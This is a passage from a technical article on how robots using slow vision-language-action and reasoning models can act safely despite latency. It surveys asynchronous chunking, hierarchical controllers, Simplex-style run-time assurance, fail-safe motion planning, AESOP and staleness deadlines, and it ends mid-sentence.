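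The old chunk also contains later movements that the robot may still change. They pull on the new chunk too, with a weight that falls the further ahead they lie. For the movement at position i, counting from zero, the weight is

W = c · (exp(c) − 1) / (exp(1) − 1), with c = (H − k − i) / (H − k − d + 1)

where H is the number of movements in a chunk. With H = 16, d = 4 and k = 5, the first four movements have weight 1. The fifth has a weight of 0.71, the eighth 0.19 and the eleventh 0.01. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model chooses them freely.

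Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. An extra 200 ms of delay did not measurably slow the robot when it used this method, but when it stopped to compute, it got slower with every increase in delay. Real-time chunking was faster even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, because the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less.

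The method can hide a latency of at most half a chunk. The robot has to execute at least d movements from each chunk, because the next chunk takes that long to compute. It also has to start the next call while at least d movements remain, so a chunk must contain at least 2d movements. The one-second chunks of π0.5 can therefore cover a latency of half a second. To cover one of Qwen3-8B's 39-second thinking answers, a chunk would have to fix the robot's movements for 78 seconds. Even within this limit, the program uses the longest recent delay as its estimate of d, and the next call may still take longer.

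### Predicting the robot's own position

A chunk can follow smoothly from the previous one and still start from the wrong place, because the model computed it for the arm's position when the call began. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by giving the model the position the arm is expected to reach by the time the chunk takes effect. The arm's movements until then are already known, so adding them to its current position gives the expected one. If the gripper is at 10 cm and has two movements of 1 cm still to make, the model plans from 12 cm.

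Supplying the new position alone isn't enough, because existing models tend to rely on the camera image and make little use of the stated position. Tang, Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model further on examples that pair one image with several later positions and the correct movements for each. In Kinetix, a set of simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, the method succeeded 81.7% of the time at a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2% for naive asynchronous execution.

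VLASH predicts only the robot's future state. The model still receives the old image, so it has no information about anything that moved unexpectedly after the image was taken.

### Correcting each movement

Sendai and colleagues propose a method, A2C2, that does use new images. At every control step, a small network takes the latest observation, the movement the chunk prescribes for that step and the movement's place in the chunk, and outputs a correction to add to the movement. The large model produces chunks as before. On simulated robot-arm tasks with a ten-step delay and 40 movements per chunk, the corrections raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%.

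The network is fast enough for this because it has a small task. It learned the typical difference between the large model's movements and a human demonstrator's, so it can shift a grasp by a few centimetres, but it was not built to choose a different object or abandon the task.

### A comparison under longer delays

Early tests of these methods mostly stopped at delays of four steps, or 80 ms. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) lists estimated delays for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, at 50 steps a second. They range from zero steps (less than 20 ms) for a powerful processor close to the robot to 13 steps for a slow connection to a distant data centre. A computer on board the robot takes two steps. Agouzoul also compared four methods at delays of up to 15 steps in Kinetix and 20 steps in LIBERO, a simulated test with a robot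 arm. The LIBERO test used SmolVLA on 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each. This small model needed 405 ms per chunk on an older graphics card, so 20 steps is a realistic delay for it.

| Method | LIBERO success, no delay | LIBERO success, 20 steps (400 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous execution | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
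| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | about 56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

A2C2 was the best method at delays of four steps or more. In Kinetix, with 16 movements per chunk, it stayed above 90% at a delay of eight steps, while naive execution fell below 40%. Real-time chunking did well at short delays, but it was hardly better than naive execution when both chunks and delays were long.

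VLASH's score is an upper limit, because in LIBERO Agouzoul gave it the arm's true future positions from recorded demonstrations, which a real robot would not have. Every delay was also constant, whereas delays on a real network vary. A good simulation score doesn't always carry over to real robots. In *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), A2C2 completed 40% of its attempts in tests on two real robot arms, compared with 65% for ordinary SmolVLA.

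LIBERO is also a weak test of how delay affects tasks with moving objects, since its scenes change slowly. Most of the loss there probably comes from the arm's own movement, which is the part that can be predicted. Chen and colleagues tested the other part by having a simulated arm try to grasp moving objects. When they raised the age of the images from two control steps to eight, their method's success rate fell from 46.9% to 31.1%, even though they had trained it to take the age into account. In LIBERO, the same method's success rate stayed at 95% or above at delays of up to 15 steps.

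They also tried five methods on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. The tasks were grasping a cube from a moving conveyor belt and returning a table tennis ball.

| Method | Median observation age | Conveyor belt | Table tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping to compute | 309 ms | 0% | 0% |
| Naive asynchronous execution | 236 ms | 20% | 5% |
| Real-time chunking | 465 ms | 0% | 0% |
| VLASH | 244 ms | 90% | 25% |
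| RAVEL | 118 ms | 95% | 75% |

VLASH and naive execution used images of about the same age, yet VLASH grasped the cube far more often. A belt moves steadily, so an old image may be enough for a model that knows where its own arm will be. A table tennis ball arrives differently each time, and there the fresher images made the larger difference. Real-time chunking did worst because its extra calculations made each call longer. (Tang, Sun and colleagues' robot returned 11 of 20 balls with VLASH, so the percentages depend a good deal on the setup.)

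RAVEL gets its fresher images by splitting the model. The slow part, which interprets the scene, runs in the background. The movement generator never waits for it and receives current images through a small additional network. The movement generator keeps a queue of partly refined movements and finishes one at every control step.

### Smooth motion and quick reaction

A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, define the reaction time as the interval from a sudden event to the robot's first response to it. The event can happen at any moment between two observations, so the robot first has to wait for its next observation and then for the whole computation. If L is the latency of a call and E the time the robot spends executing each chunk, the average reaction time is

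1.5L + 0.5E for a robot that stops to compute, and

L + 0.5E for one that computes while it moves.

Asynchronous execution eliminates the pause but shortens the average reaction time by only half the latency L. On a modest graphics card, π0.5 had a latency of 303 ms, and the robot executed each chunk for 333 ms. Asynchronous execution reduced the average reaction time from 622 to 470 ms.

In the worst case, the event happens just after the robot takes an observation. An asynchronous robot then reacts after L + E. Since it cannot start a new call before the last one finishes, E is at least L, so its worst-case reaction time is at least 2L.

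This explains why Tang, Sun and colleagues report that VLASH reacts up to 11.8 times as fast as a robot that stops to compute. On their fastest processor, the longest reaction time fell from 546 to 46 ms. The 500 ms difference is the time the slower robot spent executing a chunk before it looked again. The model took 23 ms in both cases.

Lu and colleagues shorten L itself. Models like π0.5 normally refine all the movements of a chunk in about ten steps before the robot receives any of them. The next movement is easier to predict than one a second away, so Lu and colleagues trained the model to finish it in a single step and send it immediately. The model refines the later movements while the robot is moving. For X-VLA, a similar model, this cut the wait for the first movement from 400 to 129 ms on the modest card, and the average reaction time from 600 to 229 ms.

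The model still has to process the image before it can generate its first movement, so that part of the latency remains. A reasoning model can't produce an early movement like this, because its answer comes after its thinking.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

Some robots use separate networks, running at different speeds, for interpretation and movement. In *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, a vision-language module interprets the scene and the instruction ten times a second, and another module turns the result into movements. Developers often call the slower network System 2 and the faster one System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for slow and fast thinking.

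In Helix 02, Figure's three-layer control system, the slow layer guides the middle one through internal numerical values rather than words, according to notes on Figure's announcement. Figure reports that the robot can unload and reload a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. The middle layer receives camera images directly, so it can respond to a slipping plate without waiting for the slow layer.

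A fast layer doesn't always have this freedom. Sendai and colleagues object that in designs such as GR00T N1, the fast part has to wait for the slow part's output, so the latency persists. Yan, Wang and colleagues avoid this wait by storing the slow part's latest interpretation and letting the fast part reuse it. With the UniVLA model, the fast part could run 35.6 times a second, versus 3.4 for the whole model on the same processor. In 60 attempts on real robot arms, the success rate rose from 78.3% to 93.3%, but in simulation it fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.8%.

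However, the fast part of this system works from the stored interpretation, the arm's current position and its recent movements, without a new image. If a hand enters the workspace, the arm may receive several more commands, each suited to its exact position, before one accounts for the hand. A high command rate is therefore poor evidence that the system reacts quickly. A buyer would need to know how old the newest image behind each command is.

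A fast layer with its own camera images still pursues the slow layer's latest goal. Suppose the delivery robot's planner has chosen the left corridor, and a cleaner then puts up a wet-floor sign. The fast controller can steer around the sign as an obstacle, but the planner has to decide whether the robot should take another corridor, and that takes as long as before.

### Plans with conditions for their own expiry

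A controller could use a slow planner's decision more safely if it could tell when the decision no longer applied. *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) attaches conditions for checking this to the decisions of a language model that drives a simulated car. A program works out a limited number of possible futures for each action the car could take, such as changing lanes or slowing down. In some futures traffic is normal, and in others a nearby vehicle brakes hard or cuts in. The language model picks one of these futures, and the system stores it as a forecast.

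The forecast contains the action, the time for which it applies and a fallback action. It also has validity conditions, which must remain true, and abort conditions, which must not become true. For example, the gap to the vehicle in front must stay at 12 m or more, and the forecast ends if a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds. A program checks the conditions at every step. If one is violated, or the time runs out, the car takes the fallback action and the system requests a new forecast from the language model.

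For the delivery robot, a forecast might be "keep driving across the dark patch for the next four seconds, as long as nothing is within two metres; otherwise stop". A simple program can check the distance in milliseconds, without access to the model's reasons for treating the patch as harmless.

Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit using the effective lag, which is the time the language model needs minus the time the forecast covers. They ran GPT-5.4 mini with five forecast lengths. The second column below adds the forecast length back to the effective lag.

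| Forecast length | Time needed by the model | Effective lag | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.07 s | 3.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | 3.97 s | 1.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | 3.99 s | −0.01 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | 4.02 s | −3.98 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | 4.21 s | −7.79 s | 50.0 km/h |

The effective lag falls to zero and below, but the model takes about four seconds to compute a forecast throughout. A lag of zero means that the next forecast is ready when the current one runs out. On a real road, the end of a four-second forecast that took four seconds to compute would be based on an observation made eight seconds earlier. At 68.7 km/h, the car would have driven about 150 m since that observation.

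The experiment does not show that the conditions prevent collisions. There were no collisions at any forecast length, but there were also none when the language model chose each action directly, without a forecast. Each setting had only ten runs of 20 decisions. DeepSeek-v4-flash took about 20 seconds per direct decision and still drove at 81 km/h without a collision, which would hardly be possible unless the simulation paused while the model produced each answer.

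The conditions also cover only what someone thought to include. In this system they can refer to the gap in front, the time to a collision and a score for how far traffic has departed from the forecast. A police officer waving cars to the side would not invalidate a forecast until one of these numbers changed.

### Whether these methods remove the deadline

Some of these methods let robots meet deadlines they would otherwise miss. With π0.5 on the modest card, an asynchronous robot would react to an event within about 0.64 seconds in the worst case, as long as no call took longer than the measured 303 ms. A robot that stopped to compute could take 0.94 seconds. The vehicle in the earlier example had 1.6 seconds to start braking, so a reaction within 0.64 seconds would leave time to spare.

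The same formulas give a much longer delay for a reasoning model. If Qwen3-8B took 39 seconds for every answer and the robot always requested the next one immediately, the first answer to account for a new event would arrive 39 to 78 seconds after it. The delivery robot could roll smoothly down the corridor throughout that time, following a plan made before the person stepped out of the doorway. If the robot instead stopped to wait for each answer, people nearby could at least see the delay.

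The robot could cancel the running call as soon as something happened and start another with the new image. That would cut the worst case from 78 to 39 seconds, but a faster program would have to detect the event first.

For many events, the slow model does not need to react because the fast controller will, and this is the best argument for pairing the two. But the deadline then applies to the fast controller, which has to recognise the danger and choose a suitable action without help. The slow model's better judgement can inform that decision only if it was available beforehand.

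A reasoning model can sometimes decide in advance what the robot should do. For example, it can decide that the robot should brake if anyone appears in a doorway, and a fast program can then carry out that decision within 80 ms. The futures with hard braking and sudden lane changes in Qiu and Schotten's system serve a similar purpose, although each forecast has only one fallback for everything that could go wrong. Planning ahead meets the deadline only for events that the model foresaw and a fast program can detect. Designers want a reasoning model on a robot largely to handle events that nobody foresaw, and its answers to those still take as long as before.

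## Keeping a safe action available while the model thinks

A robot can stay safe while a reasoning model thinks if it always has something harmless to do in the meantime. The argument that safety need not depend on the model's speed has four premises:

1. The machine can reach a safe state from where it is now.
2. A fast, trusted component knows the last moment at which the machine can still reach that state.
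3. This component acts at that moment, whether or not the model has answered.
4. The safe state stays safe for as long as the model needs.

If all four are true, a slow answer delays the robot but does no harm. Suppose the delivery robot sees a handwritten notice on a door 10 m ahead and asks the model whether it may go through. The robot can brake at 1 m/s², so at 1 m/s it needs half a metre to stop. If nothing else is moving, it can keep driving for 9.5 seconds. If the model hasn't answered by then, a timer applies the brakes, and the robot waits at the door for as long as the answer takes.

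Only the fourth premise depends on how long the model thinks, so the first three can be true even if nobody can bound its thinking time. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did not meet the second premise, because it began checking the hazard when it was already too late to stop within its own braking limits.

### Simple controllers that guard complicated ones

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet (2.7 km) in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. A program called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

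*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run time assurance, in which a trusted program overrides the main controller only when safety requires it. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller can be a pilot or a neural network. By the same logic, it could be a reasoning model.

The trusted program can find the last safe moment to switch to the backup controller in two ways. Engineers can calculate in advance all the states from which the backup can still save the machine, and the program then checks whether the current state is among them. This check is fast, but for complicated machines the calculation may be impossible or may leave out many states that are safe. Alternatively, the program can simulate at every step what would happen if the backup took over now, and check that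 the simulated path avoids harm and ends in a state known to be safe. This handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple baseline controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a decision module that switches to the baseline controller if the machine is about to leave its safe region. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance.

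*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list under a time limit, and a trusted program checks whether the output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, a slow but proven method sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

A control system often can't check whether a command is correct, but Sha points out that it only needs to tell whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. A short program can easily calculate whether the robot could still stop after another 10 cm, even though it can't judge whether the model has understood the notice on the door. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its main flight controller is new and complex, and the aircraft should stay within the range that a second controller,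 based on the older 747's, can handle.

The decision module runs only at intervals, so it has to switch slightly early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin by multiplying the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change by the time between checks. At 1 m/s and ten checks a second, the delivery robot would need a margin of 10 cm.

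The trusted parts also have hard deadlines. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops them also removes the protection. Language models are too slow for this role. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You* (2026) timed several models handling commands to a simulated humanoid. The fastest took a median of 1.26 seconds, while one of the safety tests allowed 500 ms. The paper concludes that time-critical rules belong in deterministic programs on board the robot.

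Even the backup controller may be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks while the system is running can replace this verification. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. A reasoning model could therefore write backup plans itself, provided a fast program checked each one and the machine kept the last plan that passed.

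### An emergency plan for every moment on the road

A car in traffic needs a new backup plan every fraction of a second, because the other vehicles keep moving. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff developed a planner that always has an emergency manoeuvre ready to stop the car without a collision.

*Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) extended this to any planner, however unreliable. In each cycle, a program takes the planner's proposed path and calculates every position that other road users could legally reach. It then finds the time-to-react, the longest the car can follow the proposed path and still have a collision-free way out. From that point on, it replaces the proposed path with an emergency manoeuvre, and the car may drive only the combined path.

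The proof that the car stays safe is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, either the program verifies a new combination of path and emergency manoeuvre, or the car continues with the previous one, which is still valid. The planner can therefore fail or take any amount of time without making the car unsafe.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 test drives with a BMW. In one, a deliberately malicious planner accelerated the car towards a foam dummy of another vehicle, and the emergency manoeuvre stopped it in time. Each check took less than 40 ms. They also applied the program to recordings of human drivers in dense traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, it would have stepped in at 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). Just under half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front.

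A gentler emergency manoeuvre is more comfortable for passengers but has to start earlier. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this trade-off and settles on braking at 4 m/s². For the earlier vehicle, travelling at 15 m/s and 40 m from an obstacle, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 7 would shorten the model's deadline to answer from 1.6 to 0.8 seconds.

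### AESOP: keeping several ways out open

A drone about to land on a burning roof may have several alternatives, such as a car park or a field, and need a language model to choose between them. A single emergency stop is of little use in this situation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps the alternatives within reach while the model decides.

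First, a fast detector looks for anything unusual. A vision program lists the objects in view, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The detector compares this embedding with those from earlier uneventful flights and raises an alarm if even the closest ones are too different. In the main tests, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of normal observations stayed below it. The detector generates no text, so it can run about 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.

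An alarm starts the slow reasoner, a larger language model. The model receives a description of the scene and a list of recovery regions, places where the drone can land or hover safely. It then decides whether the drone should carry on or go to one of these regions.

The controller makes sure that the answer will still be usable. At every step it plans a path to the goal and a path to each of several recovery regions, all within a horizon of T steps. For the first K steps, the paths to the recovery regions must use identical commands:

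uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k) for all recovery paths i and j, and for k from 0 to K

After an alarm, the drone flies this common section. It can still reach any of the regions afterwards, so the model has K steps to choose one. To keep all of them within reach, the drone usually slows down.

*Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) distinguishes such a design from fail-safe planning in the narrower sense, which first chooses the desired path and then calculates an emergency manoeuvre for it. If the main plan is required from the start to include a workable emergency plan, the planner can change the main path to keep the emergency plan possible.

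Sinha and colleagues proved that if the controller can find a valid plan at the start, the drone will always stay within its safety limits and have at least one recovery region within reach. If the model chooses a region, the drone arrives there within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the model answers within K steps.

They compared AESOP with two other controllers in 500 simulated flights, with 1.5 seconds for the model's answer.

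| Controller | Reached the region the model chose |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery path only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths ready but ignores the model's latency | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The second controller always had a recovery plan, but it kept flying normally while the model was thinking. By the time the model answered, the chosen region was often out of reach. The plan therefore helped little unless it also allowed for the thinking time.

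In tests with a real drone, another drone sometimes occupied the landing spot. The drone controlled by AESOP then pulled back, waited for the model's answer and landed on the alternative spot, or hovered if that was occupied too. When a harmless keyboard on the floor triggered the alarm, the drone slowed down until the model's answer arrived, then landed as planned.

The 100% figure means that the drone reached the region the model chose, even if the choice was wrong. In a separate test with written descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 with written-out reasoning called for a recovery in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The detector can also miss the danger, and then the system never queries the model. In simulated driving scenes, the small embedding model that allows 20 checks a second detected 69% of anomalies. A larger one detected 95% but took 0.32 seconds per observation.

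The assumption about K can fail. To choose K for the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds on average to answer each one. They set K to 4.3 seconds, which 5% of the answers exceeded. No answer was late in the actual flights, but the drone needed only a few. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average, longer than the controller's whole planning horizon of 10 seconds.

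The researchers leave the question of what the drone should do if the answer is late to future work, so AESOP as published lacks the third premise. A timer could probably supply it, because every recovery path is still open after K steps and the controller could take a preset one. K would then be a time limit chosen by the designer, and the drone's safety would no longer depend on the model meeting it. However, the preset path has to lead to a region that is safe whatever the anomaly is. A holding zone in the air might qualify, but a landing spot that could be occupied would not.

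### Staleness deadlines: letting the clock decide

Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, does include such a timer. A mobile robot in a building has to interpret a corridor sign or a delivery request, and its language model may need most of a minute. Meanwhile the robot continues with its current plan, which goes stale as people move. The staleness deadline is the last moment at which the robot can switch from this plan to braking without coming too close to anyone:

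T_safe = max { s ∈ S : h_w(x̄ₛ(τ)) − Δₛ(τ) ≥ φ and h_p(x̄ₛ(τ)) − Δₛ(τ) ≥ 0 }

Here s is a candidate time for the switch, and S contains the values from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.2. For each s, the robot predicts the state x̄ₛ(τ) it would be in at every time τ if it followed the plan until s and then braked. The clearances to walls and to people are h_w and h_p, and Δₛ(τ) is how far the robot might stray from its predicted path. The limit φ is normally zero, but it is lower if the robot starts too close to a wall, so that the robot can still move away. Both conditions must hold at every checked moment while the robot is moving.

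Suppose the robot may stray by 25 cm. If braking after 4 seconds would leave at least 40 cm of clearance, that candidate deadline passes. If braking after 4.2 seconds would leave only 20 cm, and all later candidates also fail, the deadline is 4 seconds. If no candidate passes, the robot brakes immediately.

The robot's clearance from people depends on where they might be by then. Pek and Althoff's method of covering every possible position works for a few seconds, but someone walking at 1.6 m/s could be up to 62 m away after 39 seconds. The corridors in Iqbal's test are only 3 m wide, so the robot would have to treat the whole corridor as occupied.

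Iqbal therefore uses conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from past errors. The robot predicts each person's path and draws a disc around it that grows with time. In many simulated scenes, Iqbal recorded the largest distance by which anyone strayed from the prediction, scaled by the growth of the disc. The radius of the disc covers all but a fraction δ of these errors. If a new scene comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the recorded ones, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most δ. The margin Δ for the robot's own path works the same way, with a fraction ζ. Both margins are large enough with probability at least

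1 − δ − ζ

With δ and ζ at 5% each, for example, that would be 90%. This guarantee is weaker than one that covers every possible movement, and it doesn't apply to people who behave differently from those in the simulation, such as someone who suddenly starts running.

The formula has no term for the language model. The robot brakes at T_safe if it has no approved new plan by then, so the margins hold even if the model answers late or never answers.

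If the model's answer calls for a new route, the robot keeps moving while it checks that route, so the controller schedules the change for a fixed time after the answer arrives. It estimates the range of positions and speeds the robot could have at that time and checks the route from each corner of this range against the same walls, people and margins. The robot adopts the route only if the check finishes before the scheduled change. Otherwise it keeps the old plan, and the old deadline still applies.

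### Which thinking budgets passed

Iqbal tested the method in 81,000 simulated missions. The robot had to reach a goal 25 m away by one of two routes, while four people walked through the corridors and never gave way. The answers came from Qwen3-4B, which generated 39 tokens per second on a desktop computer, 10.0 on an otherwise idle Jetson AGX Orin (a computer for robots), and 5.9 on the same Orin while it also processed 30 camera images a second.

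When the model answered immediately, it sent the robot into a closed corridor in 25% of the sign missions. With full reasoning, this fell to 1%. For deliveries, wrong decisions fell from 37% to 2%. The robot never hit a wall or a person while it was moving.

For each combination of task and computer, Iqbal tested several thinking budgets, as well as rules that choose a budget for each question according to how long the robot can keep moving. A budget or rule passed if 1,500 missions gave strong enough evidence that close calls would stay below 3%, wrong decisions below 5% and late arrivals below 10%. A result of 4.9% wrong decisions would have failed because it could easily be luck, so a budget or rule could have at most roughly 53 wrong decisions, or 3.5%, and still pass.

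Full reasoning passed on the desktop and on the idle Orin. On the busy Orin, processing the camera images slowed the model by 41%, so full reasoning made too many missions late. Short budgets led to too many wrong decisions. Only the 256-token budget passed for signs. For deliveries, all three rules passed because they chose 640 tokens for nearly every question. A budget that an engineer approves on an idle computer may therefore fail on the same computer in normal use.

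Moving until the deadline saved the most time when thinking was short. On the desktop, with 256 tokens for signs, it reduced late arrivals by 64% compared with a robot that stopped as soon as it began to think. At 39 tokens per second, 256 tokens take 6.6 seconds, less than the 10 seconds the robot may keep moving. On the busy Orin, the same 256 tokens take 43 seconds, and the robot has to stand still for most of that time unless it recalculates the deadline along the way, which Iqbal doesn't describe.

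Iqbal also ran 600 missions in real time, with the Orin running the model and controlling a simulated robot. Each row of the table covers 150 missions.

| Orin, task and budget | Thinking time | Wrong decisions | Late arrivals | Missions in which someone walked into the stopped robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, signs, 256 tokens | 26.4 s | 9 | 0 | 59 |
| Idle, deliveries, 640 tokens | 54.4 s | 4 | 1 | 37 |
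| Busy, signs, 256 tokens | 45.0 s | 9 | 3 | 53 |
| Busy, deliveries, 640 tokens | 92.5 s | 4 | 2 | 42 |

There were no close calls. Replaying recorded answers, which is cheaper, predicted wrong decisions and late arrivals fairly well. At least one of the live run and its replay recorded a failure in 32 missions, and the two agreed completely in 24 of these.

The deadline protects only against hazards that the fast program measures, which here are walls and people. If the corridor is closed because of a chemical spill, the robot may drive into the spill before the model finishes reading the sign. A detector like AESOP's could stop the robot earlier, but only if it flags the sign as unusual.

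### People who walk into a stopped robot

The last column of the table is evidence against the fourth premise. Someone walked into the stationary robot in 32% of the live missions and in 23% of the 63,000 missions in the main part of the offline test. Iqbal counts these contacts separately from close calls, and the deadline formula ignores the time after the robot has stopped, so the contacts did not break the robot's guarantee.

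The simulated people never gave way, whereas most real people would walk around a stationary robot, so the percentages are not a forecast for a real corridor. But some people in a hospital may not be able to avoid the robot, such as patients with poor eyesight, staff pushing beds backwards through doors, or people evacuating a ward in the dark.

Another reason to treat stopping as safe is that a stationary robot isn't at fault in a collision. Pek and Althoff argue that if a car using their method is in a collision, another road user must have broken the traffic rules. This may settle who is liable, but it doesn't reduce the injury. How much that matters depends on the machine. Walking into a small delivery robot may cause a bruise, while driving into a car stopped in a fast lane can be fatal.

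In a narrow corridor, extending the check to the time after the robot has stopped would make the robot brake immediately and stand there even longer. The discs around the predicted paths keep growing, so they would soon cover every place where the robot could stop, and no switching time would pass the check.

Choosing a better place to wait, such as an alcove or a strip along the wall, would help more. Pek and Althoff's emergency manoeuvres can similarly end at a standstill in "dedicated areas". But there are fewer such places than places to stop, so the robot must break off its journey earlier or make detours, and more deliveries will be late. Alternatively, the fast controller could move the robot aside whenever someone approaches. The robot would then need a trusted program that can recognise and avoid people for as long as the model thinks, which is much harder to verify than a program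 that applies the brakes.

A shorter thinking budget reduces the time the robot spends standing still, but the results for signs show that it also leads to more wrong decisions. A faster computer helps the trusted component as well. On the Orin, the timed check rejected two to seven times as many new plans as in the replay, so the robot stopped more often.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

The robot can also drive more slowly while the model thinks. In the earlier example of the notice on the door, suppose the answer will take 39 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot reaches the door after 10.5 seconds, including braking, and waits there for 28.5 seconds. At 0.26 m/s, it reaches the door just as the answer arrives. Either way, it is at the door when the answer arrives, so slowing down doesn't delay it.

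The two approaches differ when the answer comes early. After 10 seconds, the fast robot has travelled 9.9 m and the slow one 2.6 m. The slow robot has lost about 7 seconds if the answer is to go through the door, but the fast robot has 7 m more to retrace if the answer is to turn back. The slow approach is therefore better when the model often changes the plan.

Slow movement also makes the robot easier to stop if someone appears, and people can see that it hasn't broken down. But the robot still needs the timer, because the designer has to choose the speed for an expected thinking time. If the model takes longer, the robot reaches the door without an answer and has to stop.

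### Machines that cannot stop

An aeroplane must stay above a minimum speed to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues allow safe states in which the machine keeps moving. An aeroplane can fly in an obstacle-free circle, and a spacecraft can follow an orbit that keeps it at a distance from other craft.

Such a state is safe only for a limited time. Hobbs and colleagues' spacecraft example includes the remaining fuel among the safety conditions. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 30 minutes and needs 10 of them to reach a runway and land. It can circle for at most 20 minutes. That is ample time for an answer that takes 39 seconds, but it is still a deadline. The four premises then apply again, with the landed aircraft as the next safe state. If there is still no answer after 20 minutes, a trusted component has to start the approach. A machine can move through several temporary safe states, but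 it has to end in one that is permanently safe.

Circling also uses fuel and delays the flight, and it doesn't help in an emergency that gets worse with time, such as a fire on board. In its dive, the F-16 had to reach even the first safe state within seconds, too soon for a reasoning model to help.

A car that stops in a freeway lane endangers the traffic behind it. At 30 m/s, a following driver who brakes at 7 m/s² needs 64 m to stop, plus the distance covered before reacting. A hard shoulder is a better place to stop, but not every stretch of road has one, and the car may have to cross other lanes to reach it.

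Pek and Althoff's method also accepts moving safe states. A car is safe if it keeps enough distance to stop without hitting the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. For cars with equally good brakes, the distance is

v²/2a − v_f²/2a + vδ

where v is the car's own speed, v_f the speed of the vehicle in front, a the braking deceleration and δ the reaction time. If both drive at 30 m/s, the first two terms cancel. With the 0.3-second reaction time that Pek and Althoff used, the car needs a gap of 9 m. If it had to wait 39 seconds for a reasoning model to order the braking, it would need 1,170 m.

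Staying in this moving safe state requires a fast program that can steer and brake on its own for as long as the model thinks. The program has to handle bends, vehicles cutting in and the end of the lane. This makes the fallback almost a complete self-driving system, so it is hard to still claim that a simple trusted component guards a complicated one.

The guarantee also assumes that others drive legally and that the vehicle in front needs some distance to stop. If that vehicle crashes into the end of a traffic jam, it stops almost at once, and the car would need a gap of about 73 m, not 9 m, to stay safe. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into such a gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it.

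### What caution costs

Larger margins, lower speeds and other precautions make all four premises easier to satisfy, but the machine then gets less done. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies all four and makes no deliveries. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback alongside how often it collides, since a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful.

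The paper also proposes a sequence of fallbacks for a robot that has no admissible action left. The robot first brakes to a stop. If that isn't enough, it backs up to the last position from which it still had acceptable options. It then searches again with more candidate plans and a shorter horizon. If this fails, it asks a person to take over by remote control. Backing up and replanning let the robot resume its task more often, but the space behind it may no longer be free, so a fast program has to check that movement too. A remote operator can take minutes to respond and understand the scene, so the robot's stopping place has to remain safe for that long.

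## Whether a safety check can finish before the action it checks

The fast programs that stop a robot in time work with distances, speeds and positions. They can detect that the robot is about to hit a child, but not that the bottle it is bringing the child contains drain cleaner. Developers use guardrails for such checks. A guardrail is a program or model that evaluates another model's input, plan or action and can block it. Many guardrails are language models, and some reason before they answer, so the safety check can be as slow and unpredictable as the model it checks.

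A check prevents harm only if

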